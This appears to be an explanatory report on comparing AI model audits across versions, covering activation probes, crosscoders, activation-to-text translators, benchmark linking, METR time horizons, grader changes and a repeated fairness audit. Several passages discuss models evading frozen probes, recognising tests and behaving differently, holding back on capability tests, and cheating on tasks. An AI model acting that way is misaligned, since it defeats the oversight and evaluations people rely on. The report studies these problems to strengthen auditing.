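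Model stitching, as Bakker and Louizos describe it, joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the combined model still works, the upper layers can use what the other model's lower layers provide. This is evidence that whole layers are compatible, but an auditor would need another method to find where the new version represents harmfulness.

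Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each text by its relation to a fixed list of reference texts, 300 or 600 in their experiments. (They call these texts anchors; they are different from the anchor items that link two editions of a test.) For activations *u* of the text and *v* of a reference text, the new coordinate is the angle between them:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)).

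In the toy model, the angle between the harmful English prompt and the harmful French one is 53 degrees both before and after the rotation, because rotations preserve angles. The number of coordinates depends only on the number of reference texts, so models of different sizes can share a probe. A new model needs one pass over the reference texts and no labels.

The table compares a probe trained on the target model with one carried over from another model, both in these coordinates. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over several target models.

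| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target, AUC | Carried over, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to MMLU questions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The correct answer to TruthfulQA questions | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Whether a half-written maths solution will be right | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| The same, on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The successes are impressive because the models come from different developers. The failures are worrying because the carried-over probe's output doesn't reveal them. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B can detect whether the model's solution is going well, so the model clearly encodes this, but the carried-over probe did no better than chance. The same thing happened with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that accounted for most of the loss on TruthfulQA. An auditor without labelled data for the new version could not have distinguished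 these cases from a model that doesn't encode the property at all.

### Crosscoders and model diffing

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance, while model diffing looks for any differences between two versions. The standard tool for model diffing is the crosscoder.

Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders, which learn a long dictionary of directions and describe each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. In outline, it takes the activations *x*_A and *x*_B of both models on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths *f* from the two together, and reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own set of directions:

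*x*_A ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ^A and *x*_B ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ^B.

Feature 512 now has a counterpart in the other version by construction. It has a single strength *f*₅₁₂ and two directions, one in each model's coordinates. To see whether both models use it, researchers compare the lengths of the directions:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ^A‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ^A‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ^B‖).

According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a ratio near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a ratio near 1 indicates a feature specific to the first model. If the lengths were 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, the ratio would be 0.9, and an auditor would want to know what the new version had lost.

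The method tends to overstate how much two models have in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias of standard crosscoders towards shared features, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that they overestimate shared structure when the two models' activations differ a lot. That is the situation after a major release, when the auditor most needs to find the differences. One countermeasure reserves part of the dictionary, 10% in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, for features that must have the same direction in both models. These features capture the most obvious common structure and leave the rest of the dictionary free for the differences. Requiring identical directions is reasonable for a fine-tuned successor, but harder to justify for two models trained separately, because there is no reason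 to expect their coordinates to match.

A crosscoder has another drawback for records that span many years. It compares only the versions it was trained on, so a third version needs a new dictionary, in which feature 512 again represents something different. Using one dictionary for every version would solve this, and there is some evidence that a dictionary learned on one model can work on a later one. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who learned a dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary learned on the chat model itself. But the same approach worked poorly for Gemma v1 2B. In other model pairs, Galichin and colleagues found that old features stayed relevant in the chat model but became active in different patterns, so the same feature may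 no longer indicate the same thing.

*SharedSAE* (2026) presents one dictionary learned jointly across several language models and claims only that this is possible for the models it covers. It also describes others' attempts to fit a new model into a feature space that people have already labelled. This would save much of the labelling, but according to *SharedSAE*, these attempts don't establish whether the models share the space. An auditor could then end up using existing labels for features the new model doesn't have.

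### Training new versions to stay compatible

All these methods deal with a change after it has happened. A developer could instead train the new version to keep the old coordinates, which is an established practice in image search.

An image search system stores a vector for every picture in its collection and answers a query by finding the nearest vectors. When a new model produces different vectors, the operator has to process the whole collection again. To avoid this, the operator can require the new model's vectors to work with the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, give the formal definition, which goes back to Shen and colleagues in 2020. For pictures *i* and *j* and a distance *d*,

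*d*(new *i*, old *j*) ≤ *d*(old *i*, old *j*) if they belong to the same class, and

*d*(new *i*, old *j*) ≥ *d*(old *i*, old *j*) if they don't.

The definition requires the new model to place a picture among the old vectors at least as well as the old model did. The rotated toy model fails this test. If distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the two harmful prompts are 0.4 apart in the old version. The new vector for the French prompt can therefore be at most 0.4 from the old vector for the English one, but it is 1.8 away.

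Shen and colleagues made a new model compatible with an old one by freezing the old model's classifier, the final step that turns a vector into a class, and training the new model to produce vectors that this classifier could still classify. Ricci and colleagues list the drawbacks of this and later methods. A model that has to stay compatible often performs worse than one trained without that constraint. Adding dimensions for new information avoids this loss, but the model grows with every update. Learned maps from one version to the next accumulate over many updates.

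One proposal is to use the classifier's outputs as the vector. Coordinate 7 is the score for class 7 in every version, so independently trained models are largely compatible without special training. This method needs a fixed list of classes, however, and a language model's internal states have no such list. The nearest equivalent would be the next-token probabilities, but these are outputs, not internal states, and their meaning changes when the tokenizer does.

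A developer could still train a language model to stay compatible with older probes, for example by penalising it whenever last year's probes give wrong readings. The developer would have to accept some loss of performance to help auditors. It would also be optimising the model against its own monitors, which calls for caution because models have learned to evade a frozen probe. Those models were trained to lower the probe's score, whereas this training would reward accurate scores, but a model could still learn to keep an old probe accurate on the training texts while making it useless elsewhere.

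### Translating activations into text

If a program could describe an activation in plain English, an auditor could compare descriptions from different versions, because words have meanings that don't depend on any model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a translator at Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Nobody knows what an activation "really" encodes, so there is no correct description to train on. Instead, the researchers train the pair together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a good explanation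 as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The researchers trained translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Before Opus 4.6 was released, the translations helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that it did, and they confirmed these findings with other methods. On a benchmark where an agent must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with a translator did better than those without.

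Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from seeking a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks to work that can help safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That work includes monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

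Part of the motivation for recording internal states is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Auditors who have relied on comparing reasoning text across versions may need to compare something else.

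### Do two translators use words alike?

Translated logs are comparable only if each version's translator uses words in the same way, and the training method doesn't ensure this. It rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward text that is true or readable. The two halves of one translator could learn to use "cautious" for a state that the next version's translator describes as "suspicious", and both translators would still reconstruct activations well. Their wording may also differ because they start as copies of different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions become more informative as training goes on, so training the second translator for longer could make the new version's activations appear to contain more information.

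An auditor can't test this just by comparing descriptions of the same prompts, because a difference might come from the models and not from the translators. A few controls would separate the two:

1. Train two translators for the same version from different random starts. Their disagreement is the amount that occurs with no change of version at all.
2. Take an open-weight model, rotate its residual stream, and adjust its weights so that its answers stay the same. This "new version" encodes exactly the same information as the old one, so any further difference in wording comes from the translator.
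3. For two real versions, run the same prompts through both and give the old version's descriptions to the new version's reconstructor. Compare the result with the new version's real activations. Its own descriptions should set the upper limit, and descriptions of unrelated prompts the lower one.
4. Give both versions prompts with known content, some of which plainly state that the model is being tested, and count how often each translator mentions a test.

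A poor score on the third control could mean either that the two translators use words differently or that the versions are in different states. A good score is more informative, because it would be hard to get if the translators used words differently.

The fourth lets the auditor correct the counts. Let *s* be the share of test prompts on which the translator mentions a test, and *e* the share of other prompts on which it does so by mistake. If it mentions a test in a share *o* of real conversations, the corrected share is

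(*o* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In this invented example, both versions' logs mention a test in 20% of conversations.

| | *s* | *e* | Mentions in the log (*o*) | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| New version | 60% | 2% | 20% | 31% |

The raw logs show no change, but after correction, the new version internally represents conversations as tests 50% more often than the old one. The correction assumes that the translator is as accurate on real conversations as on the planted prompts. This is doubtful, because a representation that forms without prompting may look different from one that the prompt induces. The correction also assumes that telling a model it is being tested makes it represent the conversation as a test.

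Outsiders can run at least the first two controls, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with finished translators for several open models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run them. An auditor who receives translated logs for two versions should also ask for the results of such controls, and ask that the raw activations or the weights be kept so that the old record can be retranslated later with a better translator.

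## Keeping scores comparable when models, tests and graders change

Test scores can be easier to compare across model versions than activations because they count something outside the model, such as right answers. Two versions' scores are directly comparable if both answer the same questions under the same marking, but testers rarely keep these the same for long. They replace questions and graders, and even an unchanged test can stop measuring what it used to.

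### Why an unchanged test stops working

A test saturates when models get nearly everything right. The few remaining errors then can't separate a good model from a better one. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In February 2026, a progress report (METR, 2026) described the current set of tasks behind these estimates as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

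Questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, and a leak is hard to prove from scores. In March, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in at most half.

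METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change one model's result. It looks like a sign that the public tasks leaked into training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as the translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed. If it then behaves differently, its score doesn't show how it behaves outside tests. A newer version may be better at recognising tests, so a change in score between versions may not reflect a change in ordinary behaviour.

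Testers usually respond to these problems by replacing the test, which creates another problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, revised its index twice in a week around the release of GPT-6 Astra. It dropped a saturated science test, added new tests, and raised the share of hidden tests from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

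| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

If these numbers were plotted as one series, two models would appear to be getting rapidly worse. Adding the same constant to all the new scores wouldn't fix the series, because Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and Astra lost 8. Version 4.3 added tests of command-line work and workflow automation, which are Astra's strengths, so the index now rewards a somewhat different mix of abilities.

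### The Rasch model and anchor items

Examination boards have faced a similar problem for decades, since they can't give next year's students this year's questions. They put different editions of a test on one scale, which is called linking. They often do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that use the same set of answers to estimate both each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

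The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each test-taker has an ability *θ*, each item has a difficulty *b*, and only the difference between them matters:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above gives 73%, and four units above gives 98%.

The formula also shows that a saturated test barely separates strong models. On items of difficulty 0, models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3%, about one question apart on a test of 100, but on items of difficulty 4.5 they would score 38% and 62%. The standard error of an ability estimate from *n* similar items is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. With 100 items, that is 0.2 for a model that gets half of them right and 0.75 for one that gets 98.2% right.

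The model's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Each calibration therefore has an arbitrary zero. To put two editions of a test on the same scale, the tester needs anchor items, which appear in both.

In this invented example, a tester keeps four items from the old edition, adds new ones, and gives the whole set to a group of current models. The new scale has its zero at the average difficulty of the new items.

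| Anchor item | Old scale | New scale | New scale if D has leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **−0.2** | **0.3** | **−0.1** |

Without a leak, the anchors average −0.2 on the old scale and 0.3 on the new one. The items haven't changed, so the new scale must read 0.5 higher, and the tester subtracts 0.5 from every new result. A new model's ability estimate of 1.6 becomes 1.1. If its predecessor had an ability of 0.7 on the old scale, the gain is 0.4, not the 0.9 it would appear to be without the adjustment.

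### How leaked anchors bias the link

Now suppose item D has become public and the current models have seen the answer. They get it right more often, so its estimated difficulty and the average for the anchors both drop to −0.1. The shift shrinks to 0.1, and the new model's score becomes 1.5. Its gain over its predecessor doubles to 0.8, although its 1.6 came only from new, unleaked items. The leaked anchor inflates the score of every new model, including any that never saw the answer.

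In this case, a careful tester would notice that item D is the outlier, because it has moved down by 1.1 while A, B and C have each moved up by 0.5. Taking the median of the four movements instead of the mean gives the correct shift of 0.5.

But if all four anchors leaked and each became 1.6 units easier, their average on the new scale would be −1.3, the calculated shift would be −1.1, and the new model would come out at 2.7. No anchor would stand out, because all four would have moved together, as they would if the new items were 1.6 units harder. The tester can't tell from the answers alone which of these happened, and has to know which items could have leaked. That is a good reason to keep the anchors private and to mix old ones with some that testers have used only once or twice. METR's comparison with and without public tasks is a rough check of this sort.

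Anchors also have to suit the models being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a set of Rasch-calibrated anchors for language models and warns that they locate a model poorly if it falls outside the range of the models used for calibration. It proposes generating new items near the limit of such a model's ability and linking them to the existing scale. Testers need to add new items before every model gets all the anchors right, because by then the anchors can't measure how far apart the models are.

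### Fixed parameter calibration

If a tester re-estimates everything each time a dataset is added, all the earlier ability estimates shift a little and last year's published figures no longer match this year's. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tried fixed parameter calibration, which keeps the anchor items' parameters at their old values and estimates only those of the new items. The method is standard in educational testing, but they say nobody had applied it to language models.

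Their model is richer than Rasch's. A model's ability is a list of several numbers, *θ*, and each item has its own list of weights, **a**, and an intercept, *d*:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**a**·*θ* + *d*))).

The procedure works as follows:

1. Fit the parameters of the first dataset's items to the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Sort the items into clusters with similar parameters and keep the most representative item of each as an anchor.
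3. When a new dataset arrives, fit its items while holding all earlier anchors fixed, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Give a new model only the anchors, estimate its ability, and predict its score on the full datasets.

Habba and colleagues tested this on 395 models with the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error didn't grow as they added datasets, which is the most encouraging part of the result because errors could easily accumulate over a long chain of links.

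Anchors are modestly better than the much cruder method of averaging scores on random questions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between the models' predicted and true rankings was 0.94 with 100 anchors and 0.91 with 100 random questions. On MMLU, both methods reached 0.98. Anchors help most when the tester can use only a few questions. With 25 per dataset on the leaderboard, the correlation was 0.88 for anchors and 0.82 for random questions.

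The method also needs many models for calibration. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 reference models, and the error became reliable only with about 100. Someone who tests only a developer's five latest versions can't calibrate the method alone. Choosing the anchor items that best separate strong from weak models gave much larger errors than spreading the anchors across all levels of difficulty.

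Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, which simulated a growing test suite but not the changes that can happen over years, such as an anchor leaking or a new type of model arriving after the calibration. If an anchor does leak and its parameters stay fixed, the tester will overestimate the ability of models that have memorised the answer.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, raise a more general doubt about using the standard estimation methods, which were designed for human testing, because AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the same conditions. For example, an examination board typically has far more students than questions, but Habba and colleagues had 428 models with which to calibrate MMLU's 14,042 questions.

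### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies linking to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (around 40, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*) into one scale for comparing models over time. The paper notes that the index's developers describe their statistical model as similar in spirit to item response theory.

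A model does not need to be tested on every benchmark, because each benchmark acts as an anchor between the models tested on it. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks A and B and a later group on B and C, then B connects the two groups. Epoch AI has therefore kept old benchmarks such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU in the index. They can no longer separate the best models, but they place earlier models on the same scale and extend the series backwards.

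Saturated benchmarks are a problem for such an index. In a logistic model like Rasch's, a score of 100% implies infinite ability, so someone has to replace it with a slightly lower number. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, replacing it with 99% gives an ability of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. This seemingly minor choice can therefore change results at the top of the scale, where readers look first. Epoch recently adopted a Bayesian version of its method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within days, a reader, Tim H, objected to this kind of choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026).

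The index's units also have no meaning outside it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The score shows that Fable 5.2 ranks above lower-scoring models, but a reader can't tell from it what the model can do.

### METR's time-horizon series

METR's method gives the scale a unit. For a model with horizon *h* and a task that takes a human expert time *t*, it fits

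P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *β* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch formula, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. If *β* = 1 and logarithms are natural, a model with a two-hour horizon has a one-in-three chance at a four-hour task.

METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, whereas ordinary linking infers difficulty from the answers of earlier test-takers. A new task can therefore join METR's scale even if no old model attempted it. The link is only as accurate as the timings, which are rough. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses lie within a factor of four of a task's true length.

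In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the first edition of its task set with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have human timings, and the rest rely on estimates. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the horizons for six of them in minutes.

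| Model | First edition | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 snapshot | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty of the original estimates. Opus 4.5's first interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the larger task set narrowed it to 170 to 729. But estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, which makes progress look faster. The estimated doubling time for the frontier horizon since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though none of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" for the sake of a better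 test.

METR could separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software because it ran three models in all four combinations.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

From the first and last columns alone, o3 would appear to have gained 27%, with no way to tell why. The middle columns show that the new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but barely changed it on the new ones, so the rise comes from the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks, and METR takes this as evidence that both models are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Overall, METR attributes a relatively small share of the revision to the software.

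Four runs per model is a good template for changing two things at once, but the models must still be available. METR left out some of the 33 models because they were no longer available. It ran the new tasks on o1-preview and one GPT-4 snapshot in the old software before those models were retired. It added its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was then about 196 days, the same as before, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because both series use the same estimates for the earliest models.

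The series has also changed for purely statistical reasons. On 3 March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction had a smaller effect on earlier models and tended to raise the horizons of the weakest. METR also tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This *lowered* its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow. Such corrections can make old and new scores incomparable unless the tester has kept the result of each attempt and can recalculate every model's horizon.

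*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) checked whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for models. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' own successes and plotted it against human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and the line is close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

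They also point out that the same relationship may not hold for longer tasks, which METR has since added. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes far longer tasks than the original set, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If, in this new range, difficulty for models rises more slowly with the time humans need, horizons will rise sharply without an equal rise in ability.

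### When the grader is a model

A language model that grades free-text answers is as much a part of the test as the questions are, and its provider can update or retire it. If last year's grader accepted 70% of the old model's answers and this year's grader accepts 74% of the new model's, the four-point difference combines the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the grader.

A tester can separate the effect of a new grader from that of a new model by regrading stored answers. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 answers from the old model with the old grader's verdicts, and the new grader marks the same answers.

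| | New grader accepts | New grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader accepted | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Old grader rejected | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| **Total** | **660** | **340** | **1,000** |

The graders agree on 90% of the answers, but the new one is stricter and gives the old model 66% instead of 70%. When the new grader scores both models, the new model's gain is eight points rather than four.

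The tester may also want to continue the old series. Let *t* be the share of previously accepted answers that the new grader also accepts (0.90 here), and *f* the share of previously rejected answers that it accepts (0.10). If the new grader gives a model a score of *q*, the old grader would have given it about

(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

which for 74% comes to 0.64/0.80 = 80%. With 1,000 stored answers, uncertainty about *t* and *f* adds a standard error of roughly 1.2 points to this figure. With 100 answers it would add almost 4, enough to swallow many differences between successive versions.

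None of this requires the old grader, as long as someone saved its verdicts with the answers. But once it is retired, the tester can't get its verdicts on the new model's answers. The conversion assumes that *t* and *f* are the same for those answers, and they may not be. A new model may write longer answers, or write in a style that one grader rates more highly than the other does. While both graders still run, it is worth having both mark a few hundred answers from each model, and having people mark some of the answers on which the graders disagree. If the stricter grader turns out to be right, it is better to regrade the whole archive and publish a corrected series.

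A grader can also change while its name stays the same. A tester can detect this by sending the grader the same stored answers before every round of testing. The most useful answers are those the grader accepts on some attempts and rejects on others, because a small change in the grader is enough to change how often it accepts them. Border inputs are useful for detecting a changed model for the same reason.

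Automatic scoring doesn't fully solve this problem. Programs score most of METR's tasks, but METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and people then review those runs and correct the scores. A better flagging model would find more cheating and lower new scores, but leave old ones unchanged. Changing the type of grader can affect scores far more than updating a grader. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Models can't yet replace people as graders of such work without affecting the scores. In METR's November tests, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

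### Measurement invariance and evaluation awareness

All these methods assume that a test measures the same property in the same way in every system that takes it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In the terms of the Rasch model, it means that

P(right answer | ability, item, version) = P(right answer | ability, item).

Given a model's ability and the test item, knowing which version answered shouldn't help predict the score. A leaked item violates this condition, because versions exposed to it do better on it than expected for their ability.

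METR's data offer some support for the assumption. Of the many curves METR tried, the one that made success fall with task length at the same rate for every model best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. But a single number for each model leaves a lot out. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the series. If repeated attempts were independent, models would either always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. More attempts at the same anchor therefore add little, and a tester's money is better spent on more anchors.

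Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a harder case because it can affect every item at once. Let *r* be the share of test items on which a model recognises the test, *g* the rate at which it refuses dangerous requests when it does, and *u* the rate when it doesn't. The test then shows a refusal rate of

*rg* + (1 − *r*)*u*,

while ordinary users, if the model doesn't mistake their requests for tests, get *u*. Here is an invented example in which both versions refuse 99% of the requests they recognise as tests.

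| | Recognises the test (*r*) | Refuses otherwise (*u*) | Test score | Score on a disguised edition, *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 90% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| New version | 70% | 88% | 95.7% | 89.1% |

The new version scores four points higher but is less safe in use, and anchor items wouldn't reveal this mismatch. If the model recognises anchors and new items equally often, they all appear easier together, as they do when every anchor has leaked. If it recognises the anchors more often, perhaps because they follow a familiar format, the link is biased as well.

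A better check, based on the last column, is to write the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that resembles real use, and give both to each version. If the difference between the two forms is about the same for the old and new versions, awareness isn't distorting the comparison much. Here the difference grows from 0.9 to 6.6 points, and the ranking of the versions reverses. Both versions have to take the realistic form for real use, though, and a more capable model may recognize it as a test. An auditor with access to internals can estimate *r* directly with a probe or a translator, after testing that tool on each version.

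The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous abilities, but the bias would run the other way. A model that held back when it recognised a test would look less capable than it is, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the new version needs no extra safeguards.

Comparing logged runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is a poor way to measure the effect of awareness. Models probably notice the crudest test items most often, and those items may be easier to refuse anyway, so a difference between the two groups could come from the items rather than from awareness.

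### Whether a linked series can support a trend

The best argument for linked series is that different methods agree about the broad trend. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, which doesn't assume a straight-line link between human time and difficulty, also gives each AI model an ability score. When they plotted these scores without converting them back into human time, the curve almost matched METR's time-horizon curve after rescaling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time-horizon method, found in 2025 that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In either edition of that measure, Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours is more than 50 times GPT-4's few minutes. An increase that large remains clear despite errors that would invalidate a comparison between two neighbouring versions. Epoch AI also found that progress on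 several separate metrics sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024.

All these scales, however, are biased towards tasks with answers a program can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so progress there may be faster than elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges this about its own finding. Linking can't correct for abilities that neither edition tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the Epoch index both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

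Claims about rates of improvement depend most on the scale, because stretching one part of it can create an apparent speed-up even when rankings stay the same. In November, METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmarks to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

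On balance, linking scores is good enough to show that models have improved enormously at a certain kind of work, but it is usually too imprecise to show whether one version is slightly safer or more capable than the last. Running both versions on the same items, in the same month and with the same grader, answers that question more reliably than any statistical adjustment. When new tasks test something the old ones didn't, such as judgement, starting a second series of scores alongside the first works better than extending the old scale to cover both.

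## Deciding when an old audit no longer covers the current model

An audit describes a system at the time of the test, but companies and regulators rely on the results for months or years afterwards. Repeating the whole audit after every change would cost too much, while repeating it on a fixed date could leave people relying on results that are long out of date. The right interval depends on how quickly the audited properties change, which Facchini measured by running the same fairness audit three times in 13 months.

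### The same audit on three dates

Facchini told each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university changed. The name signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. The university was either prestigious (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities made 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

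| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Anthropic's added from the second date. The October runs on the original pitch also show how much a model's results change in only five weeks.

Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Founders from prestigious universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. Facchini chose this premium because it is large and common enough to track over time, and doesn't argue that it is unfair.

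### GPT-4.1 after one year

Only one of the four original models, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. The table gives the nine effects that Facchini tracked. The origin effects compare each group with white American founders, and the last two rows compare universities with those in the United States.

| Effect on the amount (*d*) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
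|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
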